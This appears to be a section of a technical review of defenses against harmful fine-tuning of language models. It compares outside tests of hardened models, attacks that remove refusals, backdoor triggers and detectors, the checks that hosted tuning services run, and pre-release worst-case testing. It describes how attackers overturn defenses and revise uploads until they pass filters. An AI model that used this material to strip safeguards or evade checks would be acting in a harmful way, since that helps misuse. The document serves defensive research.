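The survey gives two reasons not to repeat the alignment run after each customer's job. It would take a lot of computation, and it might damage what the customer paid for. The objection about computation doesn't apply to the lighter repairs. *Antidote* reports that, on one GPU, alignment took 0.92 hours, the customer's job took 0.78 hours and the repair took 0.04. Repeating the alignment would therefore more than double the GPU time for each job, while the repair adds about 5%. The gap would be much larger for a commercial model, whose alignment run uses far more than the 5,000 examples in this experiment.

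The other repairs also need little computation. Training Llama-2-7B-chat on the single refusal took a little over a minute. RESTA needs one short training run for each chat model and then only an addition for each customer. *Q-realign* (2026) takes longer, up to 40 minutes for a 7-billion-weight model on one consumer GPU, but it repairs the model during quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits so that the model needs fewer resources to run. If a host was going to quantize the model anyway, the repair adds only part of that time.

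The second reason, damage to the customer's task, is still partly valid. Antidote reduced the GSM8K model's accuracy by about a quarter. Zhang and colleagues found that adding more refusals to their repair improved safety little and noticeably lowered task performance, which supports the concern in the survey about retraining on a full alignment dataset. With one refusal, task performance fell by at most a few tenths of a point in their main tests.

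For a host with many customers, testing may cost more than the repairs. Safe LoRA's threshold, RESTA's $\gamma$ and the share of weights that Antidote removes all trade safety against task performance, and a setting that suits one model can fail on another. To choose well, the host has to generate and grade answers to several hundred harmful questions and check performance on the customer's task. Using the same settings for everyone would avoid most of this testing, but the host would then not know which customers' models were safe or which still performed their tasks.

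## How well the defenses hold, and against whom

How well a defense holds depends heavily on who is training the model. Someone who has downloaded the weights can train for as long as they like, try many settings and keep the most harmful result. A hosted service's customer gets one job at a time, on terms the host mostly sets. Researchers have tested alignment-stage defenses mainly against the first kind of attacker, and they have done badly. The defenses have done better in the few tests against a more restricted attacker, although the results differ a lot between models.

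### The dispute over TAR and RepNoise

Tamirisa and colleagues introduced TAR in 2024 and called it the first method to withstand their rigorous attack tests. Later that year, Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei and colleagues re-tested TAR and RepNoise in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They repeated the attack with different random seeds, or changed the training software, learning-rate schedule, prompt format or data. According to Zloczower and colleagues' summary of the study, these small changes were enough to overturn the original conclusions. Hossain and colleagues cite this as an example of "contested and overturned conclusions" and as a reason to build a common benchmark.

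A random seed fixes arbitrary details of a training run, such as the order of the examples. An attacker who holds the weights can rerun a failed attack with a new seed, so a defense's worst result across several seeds better predicts what a determined attacker will achieve. A careless business will probably tune its model only once, so the average across seeds is a better measure of its risk.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares the results reported in defense papers with those of outside testers. Defense papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. As far as Casper and colleagues know, the best result an outside group has confirmed is resistance to several hundred training steps. Methods that last longer tend to remove much of the model's general knowledge and fluency.

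They also doubt that more steps would help much, because even an attack of several thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. That time estimate seems too low for the longest attacks. The 10,000-step attack on O'Brien's filtered models ran for about 17 hours on two GPUs, though this is still a small expense. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether suitable training data is harder to get than computing time. Data is probably no obstacle to removing refusals, because large public collections of harmful questions and answers already exist.

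### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues tested the effect of changing only how long the attacker trains. They fine-tuned each of the 24 hardened chat models described earlier on 9,000 harmful questions and answers, in three passes, at each of three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. They attacked the four original models in the same way. At 21 points in each run, they measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, an automated judge that scores an answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it would be for the harmful request. They measured capability with 600 multiple-choice questions.

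In all 72 runs, the hardened model was more harmful at the end than at release, by 0.372 on average. That count includes any increase, however small, and the increases ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, three passes of training at the highest learning rate erased practically the whole effect of every defense. The six hardened versions ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the original model ended at 0.528.

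Zloczower and colleagues conclude that the defenses mostly delay harmful fine-tuning, but their own curves suggest that the delay is often short. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the training data, over the same stretch as for the undefended model.

VAA on Zephyr-7B-β was the one clear exception. Its harmfulness never went above 0.069 at any learning rate. However, even before any attack, the defense had lowered the model's score on the capability questions from 0.664 to 0.425, and the score fell to 0.378 by the end of the strongest attack. StrongREJECT gives low scores to useless answers as well as to refusals, so some of the apparent safety may come from the model's reduced ability. Even if the safety is real, a developer would probably not want to release a model that had lost a third of its capability score.

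In other runs harmfulness also rose, but the effect on capability varied:

- With VAA on Qwen3-8B, at the highest learning rate, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241. Capability fell from 0.455 to 0.255, about what a person would score by guessing. The attacker ended up with a nearly worthless model.
- With CTRAP on Zephyr, which is supposed to make harmful training destructive, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 and capability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501. Most attackers would accept that.
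- With Vaccine on Llama-2-7B-chat, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 and capability *improved*, from 0.451 to 0.537.

The study has several limits. Each run used a single seed, and Qi's group had found that changing the seed can change the conclusion, so the exception for VAA on Zephyr needs repeating before anyone relies on it. All the harmful data came from one dataset. The researchers also used the capability questions to choose settings for four of the defenses, which probably makes those defenses look slightly better than they are. The six methods included neither RepNoise nor TAR. The attack was simple and wasn't designed to get around a particular defense or preserve the model's general ability. A more careful attacker would presumably do at least as well.

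### Searching for the worst attack

Hossain and colleagues gave the attacker more freedom in another way. They used nine attacks on each model and tried 40 combinations of settings for nearly all of them. They excluded results where the model lost more than 10% of its MMLU-Pro score. Like Zloczower and colleagues, they used StrongREJECT, but mostly with a different judge, so the two sets of scores are not exactly comparable.

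Worst-case harmfulness was above 0.74 for all 21 models, which had 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Five of them were the published hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct mentioned earlier. Larger models were no safer in smaller trials without any defense, where a 32-billion-weight Qwen3 reached 0.88 and a 70-billion-weight Llama-3 reached 0.93.

Without the 10% limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B dropped from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro and would be of little help to anyone. Hossain and colleagues found that the smallest models refused about as rarely as the larger ones after an attack. The small models look somewhat more resistant in the results because their harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing.

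One of the published hardened models did help against accidental damage. It was hardened with contrastive representation learning (CRL), which trains a model to represent harmful prompts so similarly that it struggles to answer any of them in detail. After tuning on harmless text, average harmfulness was 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without it. After malicious attacks, it was 0.85 with or without CRL.

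Hossain and colleagues then rebuilt seven defenses (Booster, CRL, CTRL, RSN-Tune, SDD, TAR and Targeted Vaccine) and applied each to Llama-3-8B, its chat version and Qwen3-8B, producing 21 hardened models separate from the first 21. The table gives average harmfulness after malicious attacks.

| Defense | Harmfulness after malicious attacks | MMLU-Pro score before any attack |
|---|---|---|
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | Within 0.04 of the undefended model on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B | No collapse reported |
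| TAR | 0.79 instead of 0.85 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct; no effect on the other two | No collapse reported for the rebuilt version |
| CTRL, Targeted Vaccine | Still 0.70 or more | 0.07 to 0.09 on the Llama models, down from 0.38 to 0.46 |

Errors in reimplementing the defenses could have produced results like these, so Hossain and colleagues checked most of their versions against the milder attacks in the original papers. Their version of Targeted Vaccine held the share of harmful answers to 7%, better than the 15% originally reported. Their version of Booster cut harmfulness on Llama-2-7B from 0.18 to 0.03. Their version of RSN-Tune showed no benefit, but neither did the original code. For the others, the stronger attack is a more likely explanation for the results than faulty reimplementation.

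### What the defenses cost before any attack

MMLU-Pro questions usually have ten options, so a model that guesses should score about 10%. The Llama models scored below that after CTRL or Targeted Vaccine was applied. The earlier discussion traced CTRL's collapse to its substitute training data. When Hossain and colleagues removed the worked examples from the prompts, the CTRL model still failed, repeating the word "assistant" or listing the answer options. The Targeted Vaccine model copied the examples or stopped before answering, and without examples it refused too often and got many of the remaining questions wrong. Its inventors measured performance only after further tuning on a customer's task, so they may never have seen the problem.

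The version of TAR that its inventors published was the only one of the five released defenses that lowered worst-case harmfulness by a sizeable amount (0.12). After malicious attacks, it still refused 38% of the time on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. But even before any attack, it scored only 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of this gap arose because it didn't give a letter as its answer to 22% of the questions. When Hossain and colleagues had another model grade the meaning of the answers instead, the score rose only to 0.24.

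The most durable result in each study, VAA on Zephyr and the published TAR model, came with a large loss of ability. This matches the pattern Casper and colleagues describe. These results do not prove that durability requires such a loss, but outside testers have not yet shown a durable defense without one.

### A shorter attack with little harmful data

Several of the seven defenses were designed for weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues also ran a milder test in which the attacker could take at most 64 steps and only 2% of the data was harmful. They tuned two defenses against this attack, Booster and a simplified TAR whose simulated attack lasts one step instead of 64. They then attacked the hardened models using the searches described earlier.

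| Defense and model | Harmfulness without the tuned defense | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Booster on Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Booster on Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Simplified TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.22 |

The first row shows the best result for any alignment-stage defense in these outside tests. Against the full-strength attack, the same tuned Booster on the same model scored at least 0.82. A researcher who saw only one of these results would wrongly conclude either that the defense solves the problem or that it is useless.

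The weaker test looks closer to a hosted tuning job than to an attack by someone who owns the weights. This is an inference from what a host controls, since Hossain and colleagues did not design the test to imitate a hosted service. A host can cap the number of steps, and with the benchmark's batches of 16 examples, 64 steps amount to about one pass through a 1,000-example upload. A host can also filter the data, which at the error rates given earlier would reduce the harmful share of the standard upload from 10% to below 1%, a smaller share than the test allowed. In the threat model in Huang and colleagues' survey, customers cannot choose the training settings at all, whereas the attacker in the weaker test could try 40 combinations.

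If the inference is right, alignment-stage defenses may help most where a host also limits the fine-tuning job. That would weaken the argument that these defenses deserve priority because they are the only ones that remain in place after the weights are released. They do remain in place, but attackers who have the weights face none of the limits under which Booster worked.

This calls for caution because only one of the three results is strong, and Booster on Llama-3-8B left most of the harm in place. The tuned defense also lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 0.08 from about 0.45, a larger proportional loss than the benchmark's limit for attackers. Many real fine-tuning jobs also need more than one pass through the data.

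A filter would also miss an upload that contains nothing harmful. Li and colleagues reproduced an attack that overtrains a chat model on a few harmless questions and answers. Refusal rates fell from 74% to 6% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 100% to 22% for Qwen3-4B. Since the attack depends on overtraining, a host that limits repeated training on the same examples would be more likely to stop it than one that only inspects the examples. Li and colleagues recommend defenses that target overtraining, such as watching for signs of overfitting during training.

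### Learning rates and repeated passes

The best evidence on how tightly a host would have to limit the job comes from *Antidote*, which tested existing defenses to explain why a new one was necessary. Its default job made 20 passes through 5,000 examples of the SST2 sentiment task, about a hundred times as much training as in the weaker test above. When 5% of the data was harmful, the harmful score was 76.7 without a defense, 80.2 with Vaccine and 79.2 with RepNoise. When none of it was harmful, the scores were 52.3, 44.8 and 42.4. Under these settings, the two defenses lowered the score modestly when a customer's data was clean and did not lower it when 5% was harmful.

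The learning rate mattered even more. On GSM8K math problems with 20% harmful data, Vaccine's advantage over no defense shrank as the rate went up:

| Learning rate | Harmful score, no defense | Harmful score, Vaccine | GSM8K accuracy, Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 52.8 | 46.5 | 1.8 |
| 10 times higher | 70.3 | 66.0 | 10.9 |
| 100 times higher | 80.1 | 79.4 | 25.5 |
| 1,000 times higher | 77.8 | 80.6 | 24.2 |

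The protection was gone by the time the model had learned the customer's task properly. If a host kept the learning rate low enough to preserve even a four-point benefit, the customer would get less than half the achievable accuracy. Rosati and colleagues had earlier seen the same tendency in tests of RepNoise, where higher learning rates and more data generally made an attack stronger.

Defenses that act during fine-tuning had a related problem. LDIFS, one of these defenses, penalizes changes in the model's internal representations. The next table shows results for different numbers of passes through the GSM8K data.

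| Defense | Harmful score, 1 pass | Harmful score, 40 passes | Accuracy, 1 pass | Accuracy, 40 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 78.7 | 21.0 | 24.6 |
| Vaccine | 75.8 | 80.4 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| RepNoise | 76.3 | 80.8 | 19.7 | 22.7 |
| Lisa | 55.4 | 75.0 | 4.5 | 24.4 |
| LDIFS | 56.7 | 72.4 | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| Antidote | 61.5 | 63.6 | 13.6 | 13.9 |

Lisa appears to protect well only after one pass, when the model had barely started to learn math (4.5% accuracy). After ten passes, accuracy reached 21.7%, but the harmful score was 71.5. The model defended with LDIFS never learned the task. Huang and colleagues used results like these to argue for repairing models after fine-tuning. Antidote, which does this, kept the harmful score nearly level, but after 40 passes the model's accuracy was little more than half that of the undefended model.

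Vaccine and Lisa do much worse in these results than in the papers that introduced them. Tiansheng Huang is the first author of all three papers, so unfamiliarity with the methods probably doesn't explain the difference. He and his co-authors had a new method to promote, but the simplest explanation is that both sets of results are right for their own settings. If so, a host cannot use a published harmful score to predict the score for a job with a different learning rate or length.

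Li and colleagues independently tested Lisa on small models with 1 to 4 billion weights. Each fine-tuning job used 2,000 examples, 200 of them harmful. Lisa lowered the harmful score from 89.0 to 78.5 on Llama-3B-Instruct and from 90.0 to 77.5 on Qwen-4B-Instruct, with no loss of accuracy. The improvement was consistent across five models, ranging from 5.5 to 12.5 points, but a host could not serve a model that gives harmful answers to more than three quarters of the test questions.

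They also tested SaLoRA, which keeps LoRA updates away from the directions in the weights that matter most for safety. After tuning on 5,000 harmless instructions, Llama-3B-Instruct refused 99% of harmful requests with SaLoRA and 95% with ordinary LoRA. When 5% of the examples were harmful, the model refused 16% with SaLoRA and 4% without. SaLoRA may be worth using for careless customers whose data weakens refusals more than these harmless instructions did, but it would do little against a malicious customer.

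### Defenses against attacks from another stage

All the tests so far paired a defense with roughly the kind of attack it was built for. Li and colleagues ran five experiments that paired a defense from one training stage with an attack from another. For example, they tested a repair applied after fine-tuning against a backdoor that an attacker had planted during fine-tuning. The models again had 1 to 4 billion weights.

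In the first two experiments, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Antidote and Safe LoRA were then used to try to remove it. The table shows the percentage of 50 harmful requests that succeeded before and after each repair.

| Model | Antidote, with trigger | Antidote, no trigger | Safe LoRA, with trigger | Safe LoRA, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
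| Llama-1B | 94 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 96 → 100 |
| Llama-3B | 64 → 98 | 4 → 88 | 74 → 62 | 12 → 14 |
| Llama-3B-Instruct | 84 → 44 | 0 → 0 | 80 → 70 | 0 → 2 |
| Qwen-4B | 70 → 70 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 36 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen-4B-Instruct | 4 → 6 | 0 → 0 | 8 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Antidote worked on one chat model but made one base model far worse. It raised Llama-3B's compliance with harmful requests that lacked the trigger from 4% to 88%. Li and colleagues suggest that Antidote may remove weights the model needs for normal behavior when the model has not been properly aligned. Setting weights to zero is also hard to undo unless the host has kept a copy of the original weights.

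Safe LoRA did no comparable damage, and Li and colleagues judge it the more stable of the two, but its benefits are mostly small. The starting figures for the same model differ by up to 10 points between the two experiments, so drops of 8 to 12 points could be little more than noise. Only the 26-point drop on Qwen-4B is clearly larger than that variation.

The third experiment tested Safe LoRA against a backdoor hidden in a shared LoRA update, the kind users download and merge into their own models. Two of its four tests used a Llama model that already refused almost nothing, so they reveal very little. Qwen-4B-Instruct refused at least 98% of the test requests before the merge. After the merge, about 90% of the requests succeeded, and Safe LoRA lowered that rate by 3 percentage points with one kind of trigger and not at all with another. Safe LoRA gets its safety direction from the difference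 between base and chat weights, and Li and colleagues think the parts of the network containing the backdoor carry little of that difference.

A fourth experiment tested BEAT, which is meant to detect triggered prompts rather than repair the model. In its inventors' tests on an 8-billion-parameter chat model, BEAT separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. In this experiment, with false alarms held to 5%, it caught at most 2% of the triggered prompts.

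Li and colleagues hardened three models with each of three defenses (Vaccine, RepNoise and BackdoorAlign), producing nine hardened models. They then planted a backdoor in each one's embedding layer, the part of a model that turns words into numbers. The backdoor makes the model give a film review the attacker's chosen label when the review contains a trigger word. They tested three trigger words on each model. The trigger worked every time in 24 of the 27 tests and 98% of the time in the other three.

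This apparent total failure is the least surprising of the five results. Vaccine and RepNoise train a model to keep refusing harmful requests. They were not made for this attack, because a false label on a film review involves no refusal. The first three experiments are more informative about harmful fine-tuning because their backdoors did target refusals.

Hardening a model in advance can even make an attack more effective. In a separate test, Li and colleagues attacked models by editing their weights directly, without any training. The attack was weak on most of the models. On Llama-1B, however, it changed 20.7% of the eligible sentiment labels with no defense, 40.0% after Vaccine, and 4.5% after RepNoise. On Llama-3B with news topics, RepNoise made no difference, while Vaccine lowered the attack's success from 40.0% to 9.5% but also lowered accuracy from 32.3% to 12.6%.

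Li and colleagues recommend combining defenses from different stages, such as Vaccine and Lisa, which they say complement each other, but the experiment they cite tested Lisa without Vaccine. Huang and colleagues tested such combinations in *Antidote*, on SST2 with 10% to 50% harmful data. The average harmful score was 63.4 with Antidote alone, 61.0 with Vaccine added, 61.2 with Lisa added and 62.7 with all three. Gains of two points are within the error of the classifier that computes the score. The pairing of Booster and Lisa did far better in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, so combining stages can work, but apparently only when each method already has some effect by itself under the job's settings.

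## Which defenses each kind of organization can deploy today

Most papers on harmful fine-tuning assume a provider that trains a model to refuse harmful requests, fine-tunes it on customers' data and serves the result. Such a company could use every method described so far. OpenAI has been the best-known example, but it is closing its fine-tuning service.

### The end of OpenAI's fine-tuning service

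On May 7, 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organizations that had never run one. On July 2, it also stopped accepting them from organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining organizations can create new jobs until January 6, 2027.

OpenAI will serve each existing tuned model until it retires the model the customer started from. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, lists GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano as the models customers can tune. Under the schedule in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 shut down on October 23, 2026. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, their mini versions and all models tuned from them shut down on January 14, 2027. A customer who tunes GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day can use the result for about a week, unless OpenAI agrees to keep it running on dedicated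 capacity.

OpenAI also offered reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the customer writes a grader that scores the model's answers, and training favors high-scoring answers. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* limits this to o4-mini, whose tuned versions were also on the October list.

OpenAI's notices give dates for closing self-serve fine-tuning but no reason, so the closure is not evidence that OpenAI found hosted fine-tuning too dangerous to offer. A customer who started the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* guessed that the company wanted to save money.

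It does make closed models harder to study. Lyu and colleagues used this service to test PTST on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Zhang and colleagues used it to repair GPT-4.1 with a single refusal. After January, outside researchers will have no self-serve way to repeat either experiment on the same model.

Customers have also been able to tune OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Create a fine-tuning job* still explained how to start one, but the four models it named were GPT-4o mini and three older ones that OpenAI has since retired from its own service. The document is therefore weak evidence about which models Azure customers can tune now. Google and Amazon have also offered tuning of closed models on their clouds, so OpenAI's departure doesn't by itself mean that the kind of provider described in the papers has disappeared.

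On Azure, however, two companies divide that provider's work. OpenAI carries out the alignment run, and Microsoft runs the customer's tuning job and serves the tuned model. Microsoft's position resembles that of an open-weight host, except that the public cannot download the original model.

### What the services check

OpenAI checks a customer's data before training and the tuned model afterward. The data check can be strict. In the forum thread *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer reported that the tuning service rejected a file as unsafe after OpenAI's public moderation tool had approved nearly all of it, and another customer reported the same problem. Two complaints don't establish how often this happens, but they suggest that customers can't use the public tool to predict whether a file will be accepted.

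After training, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, including hate, violence, instructions for self-harm and advice on committing illegal acts. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the customer which categories failed. The guide doesn't give the thresholds. It suggests that the customer use the results to decide what to retrain, which leaves any repair to the customer.

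Microsoft described a similar process for Azure in March 2025. If the training data contained harmful content above a set severity, the job failed. The customer was not charged and received a list of the harm types found. If the data passed, Microsoft tested the tuned model for harmful answers before making it available to deploy.

Telling customers what failed helps careless ones clean up their data, but malicious ones can use the same information to revise an upload until it passes.

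*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes an attack that both checks could miss. The attacker plants a backdoor using innocuous-looking data, and the tuned model behaves well in tests that don't contain the trigger. The company can still moderate the model's answers as it serves them, but only if customers use the model through the company's interface.

OpenAI's guide describes a process with a filter and a test that can block the model. It doesn't mention changing the loss, adding refusals or repairing weights, though the company may use such methods without publishing them. Of the published defenses, only the classifier filter closely resembles the documented process.

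Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker gives customers more freedom by letting them write their own training loop. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains that the provider of such a service can still monitor use, maintain guardrails and revoke access. It considers such a service riskier than prompt-only access but less risky than publishing weights. Revoking access works only while the tuned weights stay with the provider.

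Thinking Machines Lab, which runs the tuning service Tinker, also trains and aligns its own open-weight model, Inkling. This makes it similar to the provider in the papers, except that the papers' provider also sets the loss and the learning rate, while Tinker's customers set these themselves. Anyone can also download Inkling and tune it on other machines, outside Tinker's terms.

Other open-weight hosts set their own terms, and a host that accepts only a data file keeps much more control over training than Tinker does.

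### What open-weight developers test before release

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can fine-tune the model harmfully and measure what an attacker would gain. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025, each from a different organization. Only OpenAI reported such tests, for its open-weight model gpt-oss. Six of the ten organizations mentioned selecting training data for safety, in anything from a sentence to a full section, but none mentioned training a model to resist tampering. Some developers may have done more than they reported.

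Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They trained one version on tasks related to creating biological threats, using reinforcement learning and a web browser, and another to solve hacking challenges in a coding environment. Both performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below "High" capability, the danger threshold in the company's risk policy.

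OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also reports that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored about as well as gpt-oss or better. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase what open models could do in biology. They wrote in their 2025 paper that the results contributed to the decision to release the model, and in the 2026 version that the results led them to believe the new harm would be limited.

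These tests assume an attacker can remove the model's refusals, and they measure how useful the model would then be. A developer can use the results to decide whether to publish a model, even if none of its defenses will last. Testing offers no protection once the weights are out, and a good result in biology and hacking is weak evidence that the model won't help with phishing messages, which need no rare expertise.

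Outsiders reviewed the method within narrow limits. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was wise. OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of its six most urgent recommendations and partly addressed the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance but did not disclose them. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss scored below o3, but not how far either model was from those thresholds.

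METR also points out that a biology company could retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and publish the result, and someone else could then start from that more capable version, a case the test's threat model doesn't cover.

Inkling is a second documented case. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives the model's release date as July 15, 2026, and lists fine-tuning among its intended uses. Before release, the company fine-tuned the model to find its worst-case capabilities, and four outside organizations tested it separately. According to NVIDIA, the evaluations included versions with refusals suppressed. Thinking Machines Lab concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Like the comparison for gpt-oss, this conclusion depends on which models are already available, so it would become easier to reach as other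 developers release stronger ones.

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), GLM developer Z.AI and the safety organization Concordia AI call worst-case testing under harmful fine-tuning a necessary step for an open-weight release. According to the framework, vetted security partners evaluated GLM-5.3 first, other users then got access through an interface, and the weights were released last, after the safety evaluations were complete. That account doesn't specify whether the partners fine-tuned the model.

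Some developers remove dangerous material from the training data instead. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese lab Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks because it planned to publish the weights. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the filtering. Even with the filtering, the released model was much better at hacking than the earlier Kimi K3, which had solved 33.3%.

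Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further. If Moonshot filtered only the additional data, K3.1 Pro would have kept whatever hacking knowledge K3 already had. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models from scratch and filtered all the training data. The 9.5-point difference also doesn't show how well the filtering would withstand fine-tuning on hacking material. An attacker could instead choose another open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test.

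### Sixteen methods by stage and access

The table below covers 16 of the methods from the earlier sections. A method's stage and access agree if the defender needs to control only the stage named in its label. They disagree if the method works without control of that stage or also requires control of another. Using published copies of earlier models in a post-fine-tuning defense doesn't count as controlling an earlier stage.

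"Own copy" means customers can use the method on weights they have downloaded and tune themselves. "Yes" in the customer column means they can also use it through a hosted service. The developer column assumes the developer has published the weights and doesn't run a tuning service.

| Method | Stage label | Defender must control | Closed vendor | Open-weight developer | Open-weight host | Customer | Stage and access |
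|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus filtering | Pre-training | Training corpus | Yes | Yes | No | No | Agree |
| Vaccine | Alignment | Weights before tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Own copy | **Disagree:** works on a finished chat model |
| Booster | Alignment | Weights before tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Own copy | **Disagree:** works on a finished chat model |
| TAR | Alignment | Weights before tuning; several large GPUs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Own copy | **Disagree:** works on a finished chat model |
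| LoX | Alignment | Base and chat weights | Yes | Yes | If the base model is public | Own copy, if the base model is public | **Disagree:** needs the result of the alignment run, not the run |
| Constrained fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | Loss | Yes | No | Yes | Own copy, or a service that accepts custom losses | Agree |
| Lisa | Fine-tuning | Loss and order of training | Yes | No | Yes | Own copy, or a service that accepts custom training loops | Agree |
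| SafeInstr | Fine-tuning | Training data | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | **Disagree:** needs only the data file |
| Classifier filter | Fine-tuning | Training data | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | **Disagree:** needs only the data file |
| PTST | Fine-tuning | Prompts in training and serving | Yes | No | If it serves the model | Yes | **Disagree:** also needs serving |
| Antibody | Fine-tuning | Preparation of the starting model; weight of each example | Yes | Preparation only | Yes | Own copy | **Disagree:** also needs training before the job |
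| Safe LoRA | Post-fine-tuning | Tuned and chat weights; base weights or a harmful copy | Yes | No | Yes | Own copy | Agree |
| Antidote | Post-fine-tuning | Tuned weights | Yes | No | Yes | Own copy | Agree |
| Repair with one refusal | Post-fine-tuning | Tuned weights or a second tuning job | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if the service allows another job | Agree |
| Security Vectors | Post-fine-tuning | Tuning job | Yes | No | Yes | Own copy | **Disagree:** must be in place before the job |
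| Panacea | Post-fine-tuning | Tuning job | Yes | No | Yes | Own copy | **Disagree:** computes the repair during the job |

The stage and access classifications differ in ten of the 16 rows. The list favors methods examined closely in earlier sections, so this count isn't an estimate for the whole field. A "Yes" means only that an organization can run the method, and several of these methods did badly in outside tests.

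The closed vendor can use all 16 defenses, but only while it runs a fine-tuning service. Without one, it has no customers' jobs to protect and no tuned models to repair, so the last 11 rows don't apply. The first five could still help if someone stole the weights.

A host that controls the training loop can use every defense except corpus filtering. If customers write the loop, the host can't use Security Vectors, Panacea, or the fine-tuning-stage methods that change the loss. It could still restrict customers to a hardened starting model and repair each tuned model before serving it. A service like Tinker therefore has to rely mostly on methods labeled alignment-stage or post-fine-tuning.

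An open-weight developer has the fewest options after releasing the weights, but a staged release lets it keep its other options longer. While a new model is available only through the developer's own interface, the developer has the same options as a closed vendor. It can moderate answers and, if it offers fine-tuning, use any method in the table.

A developer could also publish only part of a model. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes letting users train most of the weights while the developer protects a small part important for safety, for example by freezing or encrypting it. The method would probably count as an alignment-stage defense because the developer applies it before release, but the protection has to remain in force afterward. The paper excludes attacks that delete, bypass, replace or retrain the protected part, reasoning that they require far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning.

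That assumption is doubtful. Casper and colleagues discuss a related approach in which the developer keeps some of a model's layers on its own server, and they report that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions, at least in small models. They also don't consider such a release open-weight in the usual sense, since users can't run the whole model independently.

Model size also limits what customers can do, which the table doesn't show. Researchers tested most of these methods on models with fewer than 15 billion weights, but Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion. At one byte per weight, it takes up about 3,000 GB, so holding it in memory would require about 38 GPUs with 80 GB each. LoRA doesn't remove this requirement, because the rest of the model must still be available. A small company that wants to tune such a model will probably need a host. The company can filter its data, add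 refusals to it, and change its prompts, but only the host can practically harden or repair the weights.

Size is also an obstacle for attackers. Tse and colleagues expect the risk from the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because fine-tuning and serving these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. But they also point out that a capable team can remove a model's refusals once and publish the result, which others can then use without training anything themselves.
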